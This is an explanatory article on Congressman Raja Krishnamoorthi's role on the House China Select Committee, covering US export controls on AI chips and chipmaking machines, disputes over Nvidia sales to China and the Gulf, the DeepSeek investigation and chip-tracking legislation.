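# Raja Krishnamoorthi on US-China AI competition, chip controls and AGI

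## Krishnamoorthi's career and the House China committee

Raja Krishnamoorthi (born 1973) is an American lawyer and Democratic politician who has represented Illinois's 8th congressional district, in the suburbs of Chicago, since January 2017. From 2023 to January 2026 he was the ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) on the House of Representatives' Select Committee, which studies competition with China and its ruling Chinese Communist Party (CCP). He used the post to argue for limits on selling China chipmaking machines and AI chips, the processors that train and run artificial intelligence models. He has also backed tracking exported chips, banning Chinese AI models in federal agencies, and passing a law on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that equals or exceeds human abilities.

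Krishnamoorthi studied mechanical engineering at Princeton and earned a law degree at Harvard. He worked for the state of Illinois as a special assistant attorney general, helping to start its anti-corruption unit, and as deputy treasurer from 2007 to 2009. He was later vice-chairman of the Illinois Innovation Council and president of small technology businesses in the Chicago area, a job he left before entering Congress. In the House he joined the Intelligence Committee, which oversees the spy agencies. He was already working on Chinese technology before the Select Committee existed. In December 2022 he, the Wisconsin Republican Mike Gallagher and Senator Marco Rubio introduced a bill to ban Chinese- and Russian-owned social networks, including TikTok, from the American market. A few weeks later Gallagher became the Select Committee's first chairman, and Krishnamoorthi became its top Democrat.

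### What the committee can and cannot do

The House created the committee in January 2023 by 365 votes to 65, The Washington Times (2026) reported when Krishnamoorthi stepped down. The founding resolution, the U.S. House of Representatives' *H. Res. 11* (2023), limited it to investigating China's economic, technological and security progress and recommending policy. It can hold public hearings and publish reports but cannot take legislative action on bills. Standing committees, such as Foreign Affairs, which handles export-control bills, can amend bills, vote on them and send them to the full House. Members of the Select Committee can introduce bills, as any representative can, but must persuade another committee to act on them.

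A ranking member has even less power. Under the Select Committee on the CCP's *Rules of the Select Committee* for 2025 and 2026, the chairman sets the agenda and only he can issue subpoenas. The ranking member hires the Democratic staff, gives an opening statement at hearings and can have at least one witness called. Reports need only a majority vote, so the Republicans could have published theirs without any Democratic support. If a report carries both Krishnamoorthi's name and a chairman's, both men chose to issue it jointly.

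In ChinaFile's *The Committee that Ended the Age of Engagement?* (2024), Charles Hutzler credited Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi's committee with putting Wall Street and Silicon Valley on notice about their Chinese investments. He thought the committee might already have done its most consequential work, making US policy more confrontational. Gallagher left Congress that April, and John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, took over. Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar then published reports on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and on sales of chipmaking machines. Moolenaar called Krishnamoorthi "a steadfast voice" against the CCP in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar: Krishnamoorthi "A Steadfast Voice"* (2026).

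Colleagues' tributes are not strong evidence, and Rush Doshi and Michael Wessel gave a cooler assessment in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Democrats Should Repurpose, Not Retire, the China Select Committee*, published in November 2026. They judged that the committee had done important bipartisan work but had generally reflected the preferences of the Republican majority that built it. They also thought it had studied what China does far more closely than what the United States must do to strengthen itself.

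### How export controls work

Much of the committee's technology policy concerns export controls, which forbid selling a product to certain countries or buyers, or require a government licence to do so. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes the rules and grants the licences for goods with both civilian and military uses, consulting the Defense, State and Energy departments. Most ordinary commercial goods need no licence.

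The Entity List restricts who can buy US technology. Officials from those departments add a foreign company, university or institute to it when they judge that its activities threaten US security or foreign policy. Suppliers then need a licence to sell it US technology, and Commerce usually refuses. The list identifies buyers by name, which is a weakness. In 2023 a listed company could order through a subsidiary that the government had not named, because the subsidiary counted as a separate buyer.

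On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration added controls that applied to China as a whole. Suppliers now needed a licence to sell anyone in China a chip that exceeded limits on both how fast it calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The second limit matters because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia's A100, then a standard chip for training AI, exceeded both limits. The rules also covered equipment bound for Chinese factories that make advanced chips (for processors, those with features of 14 or 16 nanometres or finer). Americans needed a licence to help such factories.

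Nvidia responded with the A800, essentially an A100 with slower data links. The Commerce Department revised the limits in October 2023 to cover it, and Nvidia then designed the H20 to comply with the new ones. The H20 later became the subject of one of Krishnamoorthi's main disputes with the Trump administration.

### "Reset, Prevent, Build"

The founding resolution required the committee to send its policy recommendations to the standing committees by the end of 2023. On December 12 of that year, the Select Committee on the CCP (2023) adopted a 53-page strategy, *Reset, Prevent, Build*. Its three parts call for resetting the terms of trade with China, preventing American money and technology from helping China's military and its human rights abuses, and building up American technology and supply chains together with allies.

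The Select Committee on the CCP's *Select Committee Adopts Proposal to Reset Economic Relationship* (2023) puts the number of recommendations at "nearly 150", while DLA Piper's *Analyzing the Report from the House Select Committee on Strategic Competition* (2023) gives 15. Both totals are defensible, because the recommendations are grouped under 15 headings with 130 numbered items, and counting the lettered sub-items separately gives about 150.

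Krishnamoorthi's own contribution to the argument was about lost industry. At a hearing in May 2023, in remarks that the report quotes, he compared the present with 1978, when China began to open its economy. In 1978 the United States made four times as much steel as China and 36 times as many cars. China now makes twelve times as much steel as the United States and nearly three times as many cars. These figures show how far China has risen, but not how much of the rise came from the subsidies, theft or forced technology transfer that the report blames, and how much from ordinary growth in a very large and once very poor country.

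The committee said it had adopted the report on an "overwhelmingly bipartisan basis". *Assessing the Select Committee’s Report on Economic Competition with China*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, described intensive negotiations between the parties beforehand. Jake Auchincloss, a Massachusetts Democrat, voted no, while Dusty Johnson, a South Dakota Republican, voted yes but shared some of his reservations. In *Parallel Opinion to “Reset, Prevent, Build”*, Auchincloss and Johnson (2023) objected to the report's industrial policy. They argued that tariffs, restrictions and subsidies could raise consumer prices and weaken businesses' incentives, and that directed research funding could pull science away from work driven by curiosity. They wanted the committee to spend its political capital on bills that members had already drafted. None of the items they singled out as problematic was an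 export control, so the open disagreement in 2023 was about trade and subsidies, and chips were closer to common ground.

The report took the October 2022 rules on chips and chipmaking machines as its model. The committee wanted Commerce to adopt similar country-wide controls for other technologies, regardless of the buyer or stated use, and to refuse licences as a matter of policy for items it controls on national security grounds. It based this on China's policy of "military-civil fusion", under which civilian and military developers share technology. If a chip sold to a civilian company can end up in a weapons laboratory, a licensing officer learns little from checking the buyer. The argument is strong for chips with obvious military uses but weakens as the list of technologies grows, and the committee's list included AI, quantum computing, biotechnology, advanced materials and energy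 research.

Chipmaking machines had no item of their own, but the proposed policy of refusal would cover many of them because they fall under national security controls. The committee returned to them in a separate report in October 2025.

Several of the more specific proposals have later counterparts:

- *Subsidiaries.* The committee wanted the Entity List to cover the subsidiaries of listed companies. In September 2025 Commerce extended it to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then in November suspended the change for a year under a trade truce with Beijing.
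- *Huawei.* The report called for an end to all US technology sales to Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese telecoms companies, and for the revocation of existing licences. In May 2024 Commerce revoked some of the licences under which Intel and Qualcomm had been selling chips to Huawei.
- *Cloud computing.* A Chinese company that rents time on a chip in a data centre abroad has imported nothing, so it could use online what it could not buy. The committee proposed a limit on the computing power that foreign adversaries could obtain in this way, and a duty on American cloud companies to check who their customers are. The House passed a bill on remote access in September 2024.
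- *Older chips.* The committee asked for import duties on the cheap, older kinds of Chinese chip that go into cars and appliances, fearing that dominance there would give Beijing leverage over the world economy. The US tariff on Chinese semiconductors rose from 25 to 50 percent in January 2025.

The sequence of events does not prove that the report was the cause in any of these cases. Commerce officials and other committees were working on the same problems, and some of the ideas were older than the Select Committee.

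The committee proposed letting the president ban AI products from the US market if a foreign adversary owns, controls or developed them. It also proposed new procurement rules to keep federal agencies from buying such technology. A 2025 bill on Chinese AI models revived the procurement idea.

Although the committee focuses on China, the third part of its report also proposes a short programme of domestic AI regulation. The Commerce Department would write rules on risk assessment, safeguards, monitoring after release and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. Developers of powerful open-source models, which anyone can download, would have to report them to the government before release. If officials found that a model could perform tasks relevant to national security, they could restrict publication of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The stated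 purpose was to keep the United States ahead and to stop adversaries from exploiting American advances. It did not include preventing harm from an AI system acting on its own, a danger Krishnamoorthi took up later, at a hearing in June 2025.

Part of this programme was already policy, because President Biden had issued an order six weeks earlier requiring developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. In May 2024 Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar introduced the ENFORCE Act with two members of the Foreign Affairs Committee. The bill would have let the Commerce Department require licences to export AI models themselves, but it did not become law in that Congress.

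**American investment in China.** Money can help a Chinese AI company as much as chips can, and venture capital firms often provide advice and contacts too. In 2023 the committee investigated four American venture firms that had funded Chinese AI and semiconductor companies with ties to the military and intelligence services. It also examined BlackRock, the largest asset manager, and MSCI, whose stock indexes many funds use to choose investments. The report recommended a general ban on investment in Chinese companies on US government blacklists. For critical technologies, it recommended a law restricting investment in whole sectors, building on an order Biden issued in August 2023.

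Of the report's recommendations on technology, those on investment in China have had the most visible results. The Treasury Department's rule under Biden's order took effect in January 2025 and covers semiconductors, quantum computing and AI. Congress then put investment restrictions into the annual defence bill that became law in December 2025. Doshi and Wessel credit the committee with giving others in Congress a "jump start" on the subject, which seems fair, since the order came first. The Treasury rule is also much narrower than the committee's proposal. It does not restrict purchases of publicly traded shares, which is how most American savers acquire stakes in Chinese companies.

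Of the recommendations in the committee's report, the one that most clearly led to a law was to force the sale of TikTok or, failing that, ban it. Gallagher and Krishnamoorthi introduced a bill to do this in March 2024, and Biden signed a version of it in April. The two leaders wrote the legislation themselves, but had to find the votes for it outside their committee because its powers were limited.

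### Departure from the leadership

On January 5, 2026, Krishnamoorthi announced that he would step down as ranking member later that month. He gave no reason in his statement, published in the Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi to Step Down as Ranking Member of House Select Committee* (2026). He was then running for the Illinois Senate seat that Richard Durbin was leaving. He described himself as the first South Asian American to lead a congressional committee for either party and urged colleagues to compete with China "without succumbing to fear or prejudice".

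House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries named Ro Khanna of California as Krishnamoorthi's successor the same day (Office of the House Democratic Leader, *Leader Jeffries Statement on the House Select Committee on the Strategic Competition*, 2026). Khanna promised "changes in tone", but he agreed with Krishnamoorthi about AI exports to China. According to The Washington Times, Khanna criticised President Trump for relaxing limits on them.

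Krishnamoorthi lost the Senate primary to Juliana Stratton in March 2026 and has remained an ordinary member of the Select Committee. Democrats won the House in November 2026, and the new majority will decide in January whether to renew the committee. In *Moolenaar: The Select Committee on China Should Continue* (Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), Moolenaar asked for two more years, citing the competition in AI. Some Democrats on the Foreign Affairs Committee want to let it lapse. Krishnamoorthi will not have a vote, because he ran for the Senate instead of re-election and leaves the House when his term ends on January 3, 2027.

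## Opposing sales of AI chips and chipmaking machines to China

### The H20 dispute

The H20 complies with the October 2023 limits because it calculates at only about 15 percent of the speed of the H100, Nvidia's leading chip at the time. But its memory is faster than the H100's. Running a finished model, called inference, makes different demands on a chip than training does. The model produces its answer one word fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip must read much of the model from memory again. A chip with fast memory can therefore do inference well even if it calculates relatively slowly.

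Moolenaar made the committee's technical case against the H20 in a July 18, 2025 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2025). He wrote that the chip significantly outperformed anything Huawei could make, particularly in memory. He was right about memory, which is slower on Huawei's Ascend 910C, but a single 910C calculates about five times as fast as an H20. His argument about quantity was stronger. A Commerce official had estimated in June that Huawei could make about 200,000 advanced chips in 2025, while American companies expected to deploy more than 14 million. Nvidia could therefore supply more H20s than any Chinese company could match, and Moolenaar thought a ban was unlikely simply to shift demand to Huawei. He proposed letting China buy chips only slightly better than those it could already make at scale.

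In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia's sales of the H20 chip to China by requiring a licence for them. In mid-July it changed course, and Nvidia announced that it would apply to resume sales. Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then described the restrictions as a "negotiating chip" in trade talks with Beijing.

On July 28 Krishnamoorthi and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, wrote to Lutnick to object. They argued that using the controls as leverage "undermines their core purpose", which is national security, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Krishnamoorthi and Meeks to Trump Administration* (2025). They also said that the "negotiating chip" remarks contradicted sworn testimony by Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls. The timing troubled them too, because the New York Times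 had reported that Trump made the decision in a meeting with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, without consulting the secretaries of Commerce, Defense, State or Energy. The two Democrats wrote that adversaries would conclude that the right corporate leader could talk the president out of a security policy.

Their best argument was about allies. The Netherlands and Japan restrict their own makers of chipmaking machines largely because Washington has told them that Chinese chips are a security problem. If Washington is willing to trade away its own restrictions, the two governments have less reason to keep theirs. They were less convincing about what the United States stood to gain. They dismissed "short-term trade benefits", but China had restricted exports of rare-earth magnets that spring, and some car factories had stopped work for lack of them. Lutnick had linked the H20 to a deal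 on those magnets. A government can reasonably give up one security measure to relieve a more urgent problem. Whether this was a good trade depends on how much the H20 would have helped China, which they did not try to estimate.

### Payment for licences, and the H200

In August 2025 the administration agreed to grant licences to Nvidia and its rival AMD in return for 15 percent of their revenue from the Chinese sales. Krishnamoorthi called this "a dangerous misuse of export controls" (New India Abroad, *U.S. lawmaker slams reported Nvidia, AMD China export arrangement*). In November he and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to stop the government from charging for export licences (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Krishnamoorthi, Kamlager-Dove Introduce Legislation to Stop Trump’s Illegal Pay-to-Play Scheme*, 2025). They already had a legal case, because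 the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids fees for licence applications and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. The payments also give the government a bad incentive, because it earns more as more chips go to China.

In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in return for a 25 percent payment. The H200 calculates nearly seven times as fast as the H20, and Reuters' *Warren Wants Jensen Huang to Testify on H200 Sales to China* (2025) described it as Nvidia's second-most advanced AI chip. In July, Lutnick had defended H20 sales by saying that China would get only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

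Krishnamoorthi and Ami Bera, a California Democrat, proposed taking the decision away from the president by requiring a vote of Congress before any advanced AI chip could go to China. "Either Congress says 'yes,' or it doesn't go at all," Krishnamoorthi said in the South Asian Herald. In January 2026 the Foreign Affairs Committee approved a milder bill that would give Congress the kind of review it has over arms sales, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). The bill would also ban sales of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, for at least two years. If Congress did nothing, the Krishnamoorthi-Bera bill would block a sale, while the arms-sale procedure would let it go ahead unless Congress passed a resolution against it, which the president could veto.

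### The argument for selling

Nvidia and the administration argue that American sales keep the world building on American technology. Most AI developers write programs for Nvidia's software, CUDA, which runs only on Nvidia chips. A developer who switches to Huawei must rewrite and retest much of that work. If Washington forces Chinese companies to switch, the argument goes, they will improve Huawei's software, and Huawei can then sell other countries a complete alternative to Nvidia's chips and software. Huang told reporters in December 2025 that restrictions had not slowed China's progress and that Nvidia should offer China "the most competitive chips we can". Broadband Breakfast's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Visits Republicans* also quotes him as saying that China would no longer accept degraded chips, which would rule out Moolenaar's compromise.

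White House officials also reportedly found that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system performed as well as a comparable Nvidia system built with Blackwell chips, and they expected Huawei to make a few million 910C chips in 2026. Moolenaar replied in a second letter to Lutnick on December 12, which the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) also published, that the Huawei system needs more than five times as many chips as Nvidia's. The research firm TechInsights had also found that key parts of the 910C came from Taiwan and South Korea, and Moolenaar said Huawei had obtained them illegally. Huawei's next design, which a Chinese factory was to make, was less capable. Moolenaar argued that the total computing power a country can assemble matters more than the power of one system, and that the United States had roughly 75 percent of the world's supply.

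Fox Business' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang warns China has ‘all the chips they need’* reported that by May 2026 Huang was saying China had all the chips it needed and Huawei was "flourishing in our absence". The claim about Huawei supports his case, but the claim that China has enough chips is hard to reconcile with Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), which noted that Chinese AI companies were still trying to rent Nvidia-powered computers abroad in November. Beijing has also weakened the argument for selling by discouraging its companies from buying Nvidia's chips. It wants Huawei to succeed whether or not Washington allows sales, so lifting the controls would probably not keep China dependent on CUDA for long. The risk that Huawei takes customers in other countries is more serious, though it first needs enough chips to export.

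### Nvidia's revenue

At a hearing on June 25, 2025, Krishnamoorthi disputed Nvidia's claim that the controls would stunt its growth. The transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), records him showing a chart of the company's revenue after the controls began and telling Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that revenue had instead "surged to new highs". He attributed the rise to the "insatiable appetite" for chips at companies like Clark's. Clark agreed, saying that every leading AI company had underestimated how much computing power it would need.

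Nvidia's revenue did rise, from $27 billion in the year to January 2023 to $130 billion two years later. But for most of that time Nvidia was still selling to China. Its sales there, including Hong Kong, roughly tripled over the same period to about $17 billion, because the controls allowed weaker chips such as the H20. The chart therefore shows little about how much losing the Chinese market costs Nvidia.

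The April 2025 restriction is a better test of Krishnamoorthi's claim that demand elsewhere could sustain Nvidia. The company took a $4.5 billion charge, largely for H20 stock and orders it could no longer use, and estimated that it would lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter. Despite these losses, its total revenue grew by more than half from the year before, so he was right.

How much export controls cost Nvidia in the long run depends on supply. When factories cannot meet demand, a chip that Nvidia does not sell to China can go to an American buyer instead. The GAIN AI Act, a 2025 proposal, rested on this reasoning and would have given American customers first claim on controlled chips. White House officials urged Congress to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Asks Congress to Reject Bill Curbing Nvidia Exports* (2025), and it did not get into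 that year's defence bill. The reasoning works less well for a chip like the H20, which Nvidia made for China and few others wanted. Revenue figures also do not resolve Huang's main worry, which is the future of Huawei.

Clark was not a neutral witness either. Anthropic buys large amounts of computing power and competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits as both a buyer and a competitor if fewer chips go to China.

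### Chips for the Gulf

Krishnamoorthi also opposed some sales to countries friendly to the United States. In November 2025 the administration authorised exports of Blackwell chips to companies in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. In a November 20 statement, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats as *Krishnamoorthi* (2025), he called this "an extraordinary national security mistake" and demanded a briefing. He said that the buyers had "deep ties to Beijing" and that the administration had obtained no guardrails or meaningful concessions in return.

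Chips in the Gulf could be shipped on to China or rented remotely by Chinese companies. The Biden administration had tried to address both possibilities in a January 2025 rule, which Krishnamoorthi supported. The rule put no limit on sales to 18 close allies, kept the ban on sales to China and similar countries, and capped the number of chips sold to most other countries, including Saudi Arabia and the UAE. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would scrap the rule.

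His charge that there were no guardrails was overstated, since the Commerce Department said the buyers would have to meet security and reporting requirements. One buyer, the Emirati company G42, had also promised to remove Huawei equipment and had sold its Chinese investments. Krishnamoorthi could fairly reply that such promises are only as reliable as the inspections that check them. Clark had taken a middle position at the June hearing. He wanted to deny China direct access to chips but was willing to build data centres around the world if their operators could tell who was using them.

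### Machines for making chips

If China cannot buy chips, it can try to make them, but only a few companies can build the machines it needs. In November 2024, Krishnamoorthi and Moolenaar began asking five of these companies about their Chinese business: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. They published the results in October 2025 as *Selling the Forges of the Future*. The committee calculated from the companies' sales information that Chinese customers had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five in 2024. This was 66 percent more than in 2022, when the main controls began, and nearly 39 percent of the companies' combined sales.

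Most of these sales were legal, and the committee blamed gaps in the rules. Many American controls apply only to listed buyers. Dutch and Japanese controls mostly cover particular types of machine and contain fewer bans on named Chinese companies. ASML and Tokyo Electron could therefore supply some customers that the American companies had to refuse. The committee recommended replacing bans on individual chipmakers with country-wide bans, aligning more closely with allies, and limiting the components that China needs to build its own machines.

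The $38 billion includes machines for older kinds of chip, and Chinese factories were stockpiling because they expected tighter rules. Some of the rise since 2022 is therefore a reaction to the controls and does not show that they had no effect. Two months after the report, Moolenaar himself wrote in his H200 letter that controls on equipment and memory had kept Chinese companies from making advanced AI chips at scale. The report and the letter are compatible if the controls have worked on the most advanced machines and failed on the rest, but the October figures do not separate the two groups clearly.

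American toolmakers have long complained that they lose business to foreign rivals when rules apply only to them, and the report supported that complaint. Mark Dougherty, president of Tokyo Electron's American unit, said that the industry's sales to China had begun to fall in 2025, partly because of new rules, and that he would welcome more coordination between Washington and Tokyo.

### The Megaspeed affair

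Krishnamoorthi had already given up the committee post when the dispute over Nvidia became a scandal. The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company and Nvidia customer, since 2024 on suspicion of passing restricted chips to China. US officials also suspect one of its former executives of spying for China, which Beijing denies. Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, after reports of his relationship with her.

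Huang was gone for eleven days. Nvidia's board turned down his offer to return, then reinstated him on November 23. Huamani and Madhani (2026) reported in *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* that Trump took credit for the reversal and said his administration had assured Nvidia that Huang's return raised no security concerns.

Nobody has publicly proved that Megaspeed sent chips to China. Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026) lists no charges or court filings, and most public information about the case comes from unnamed officials. Some told The New York Times that Nvidia's general counsel had contacted the investigators in August 2025, citing Kessler's permission, and that the case later moved to the Justice Department. The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

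Huang testified under oath to three House committees on December 1. He said that as far as he knew Megaspeed had not diverted chips, that he did not believe he had given the executive sensitive information, and that Nvidia had obeyed the export rules (ABC News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang faces a widening probe as livid lawmakers demand answers*, 2026). Moolenaar said he had "a hard time believing" Huang's professed ignorance of the threat from Chinese espionage. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reported that Huang accepted that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China, but that admission concerns smuggling in general and does not settle the allegation against Megaspeed.

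In a Bloomberg Television interview in mid-November, Krishnamoorthi called for an investigation and for tighter chip controls before the end of the year. According to EconoTimes' *US lawmaker seeks tighter chip export controls over Nvidia concerns* (2026), he wanted to know what damage Huang had done to national security, what Huang knew about chips moving to China, and whether banned Chinese companies had used Megaspeed's data centres remotely. He also alleged that China's Ministry of State Security had learned important secrets about Nvidia, and that Trump and Lutnick had refused to blacklist Megaspeed. He said Lutnick should go if it proved true that he had declined to enforce the controls.

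Krishnamoorthi also urged the Senate to pass legislation that he said he had steered through the House. EconoTimes does not name the bill. It was most likely the Remote Access Security Act, which passed the House in January 2026 and would let the Commerce Department control the rental of chips in overseas data centres. Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, sponsored that bill, so "steered" may overstate Krishnamoorthi's role.

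The Commerce Department acted on remote access itself on November 16, the day after EconoTimes reported the interview. Its new rule aims to stop Chinese AI companies from using advanced American chips abroad, and Moolenaar welcomed it in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month that exporters now need a licence for chips bound for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The rule could matter a good deal, since Reuters had reported days earlier that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent computing power abroad because they feared such a restriction. But a later administration can withdraw a rule far more easily than it can repeal a law, which is a reason to want the bill as well.

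### The 2026 defence bill

Separate bills to tighten controls were moving slowly, so their supporters had already turned to the annual defence bill. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that senators were preparing in July 2026 to attach three of the bills to it. Beijing objected that the measures would threaten global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). After Huang's resignation, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a consensus was developing in Congress on limiting chip exports to China.

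On December 3 Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that the sponsors needed from congressional leaders to include the measures. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described them as they then stood:

- *AI Overwatch Act.* It would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access. The version that the House committee approved in January had a ban of at least two years.
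- *MATCH Act.* Allies would have 150 days to bring their controls on chipmaking machines into line with American ones, which was a main recommendation of the October 2025 report. Negotiators softened the part on repairs, so that ASML and others would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.
- *Chip Security Act.* Exporters would have to use location tracking or inventory checks to detect diversion.

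None of this would ban the H200, which the Commerce Department could keep licensing case by case. Congress could object to a licence, but the president would still decide first, a power Krishnamoorthi and Bera had wanted to take from him. The immediate effect on Nvidia would probably be small, because it has stopped selling H200s under licence and has told investors to expect no revenue from China. ASML has more to lose, because it expects China to provide about 20 percent of its revenue in 2026.

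Some conservatives opposed using the defence bill for this purpose. Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that the bill should leave out chip controls because they would harm the American chip industry. By December 5 the leaders had not published a final text, neither chamber had voted on one, and lawmakers were still seeking Trump's approval.

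## The DeepSeek investigation and the bills on chip tracking and Chinese AI models

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that shares a founder with the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. R1 did about as well on standard tests as OpenAI's reasoning model, o1. DeepSeek released R1's weights and a chatbot app for free. Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day, as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many chips. The Select Committee suspected that DeepSeek had relied on American technology more than it admitted.

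In April, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi published the results of their investigation in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report by the House Select Committee on the CCP. It recommended location checks for exported chips and a ban on Chinese models in federal agencies. By the end of June, Krishnamoorthi had sponsored or cosponsored a bill on each proposal.

### The case against DeepSeek

The committee's firmest evidence about user data was DeepSeek's own statement, in its privacy policy, that it stores users' information in China, where the law can compel companies to share data with the state. The information includes chat histories, device details and typing patterns. The committee also cited researchers who found that the app sent much of its data without proper encryption, and it noted tracking tools from ByteDance, Baidu and Tencent.

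The committee's claim about China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company barred from the American market since 2019, was weaker. Researchers at Feroot Security had found links to China Mobile in the code of DeepSeek's web login page. The committee's leaders wrote in their summary that DeepSeek "funnels" Americans' data through China Mobile's infrastructure, but later in the report they conceded that the extent of the transmission was unconfirmed. The Associated Press, which they cited, had reported that researchers saw no data going to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America, but could not rule it out for some users. Beijing could demand the data, but the committee gave no example of an intelligence service obtaining it.

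The evidence that DeepSeek censors its answers is strong. Chinese rules require AI-generated content to reflect "core socialist values", and anyone can check by asking DeepSeek about Taiwan. The committee says the chatbot alters or suppresses 85 percent of answers on sensitive topics. That figure comes from Promptfoo, a company that tests AI models. Promptfoo wrote its questions to provoke censorship, so the figure does not describe ordinary use. A filter on DeepSeek's service deletes some answers as they appear, and training has also biased the model itself.

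The committee concluded that it was "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used distillation, copying the abilities of American models by training on their outputs. OpenAI had told the committee in writing that DeepSeek employees got around restrictions to extract the reasoning of OpenAI's models, and used those models to grade answers and filter training data. R1's phrasing also resembled that of OpenAI's models. According to the committee, DeepSeek staff used aliases and bought dozens of accounts through a network of foreign banking channels.

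The committee published no account records, and its informants compete with DeepSeek. OpenAI was more careful than the committee, writing only that the extracted reasoning "can be used" for distillation. DeepSeek replied in a *Nature* paper on R1 in September 2025. It denied training R1 on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model might contain text written by OpenAI's models. Both accounts could be partly true, because using a rival's model to grade answers is different from copying its reasoning. The committee called the practice unlawful and described it as stealing, but the only rule it quoted was from OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid customers from using its outputs to build competing models.

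The chip count came from the research firm SemiAnalysis, which estimated that DeepSeek had access to about 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100. The committee wrote that the US currently restricted exports of these chips to China. That was true in April 2025, but most of the chips had been legal to export when Nvidia sold them. The H20 was legal until that month, and the H800, a version of the H100 with slower data links, was legal until October 2023. High-Flyer bought its A100s before the 2022 controls. Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, clearly suggest smuggling, and their number is an estimate. DeepSeek has said that it used H800s to train R1 and the model R1 was built on.

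Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP were suitably cautious when they announced the report, writing that the chips "may have been obtained" by evading the controls. The report went further in places. It stated that Singapore had charged three people in connection with illegal exports of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek, but the Reuters headline in its footnote described fraud charges that the media had linked to Nvidia chips. The committee also noted that Singapore accounted for a large share of Nvidia's sales but less than 2 percent of revenue from shipments. That gap deserves questions, but Nvidia says customers use Singapore offices for billing and take delivery elsewhere.

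Nvidia responded on X that it follows the government's rules, according to PYMNTS's *House Select Committee Says DeepSeek Is Threat to US Security*. The committee then obtained documents from the company. In a January 2026 letter about the documents (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026), Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical help and that the Chinese military now used DeepSeek's models. He accepted that there had been no public sign of military use when Nvidia helped. A more direct allegation of smuggling came the next month, when Reuters quoted a US official as saying that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has never had permission to sell in China.

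### The Chip Security Act

The committee wanted exporters to install location checks on chips bound for countries where diversion was likely. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House on May 15, 2025, covered exports of advanced AI chips to any country. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, is the lead sponsor, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who has designed computer chips, is his main Democratic partner. Krishnamoorthi was one of seven original cosponsors. Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a Senate version six days earlier.

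Krishnamoorthi helped make the case for the bill, and his support meant that both of the Select Committee's leaders backed it. In the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' statement *Krishnamoorthi, Foster, Huizenga, Moolenaar Introduce Bill to Stop Smuggling* (2025), he called it a "commonsense measure" and praised Foster's expertise. Foster had been working on the technical idea independently. Before the bill was introduced, he told Reuters that he also wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but the bill did not require this.

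As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would require every covered chip to have a way to verify its location before it could be exported. A company with an export licence would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, that the wrong customer had it, or that someone had tampered with it. The Commerce Department could keep a record of where each chip was and who was using it.

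The Foreign Affairs Committee approved a looser version on March 26, 2026, by 42 votes to 0, according to The Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Laiba Rehman, 2026) quotes the new text and compares its deadlines with the old ones. Rehman is a blogger with no legal training, but the wording makes the differences clear.

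| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for securing exported chips | 180 days | One year |
| Method | Location verification | Site audits, company attestations, signal-based location checks, or another method Commerce accepts |
| Deadline for the reporting rule | 180 days | One year |
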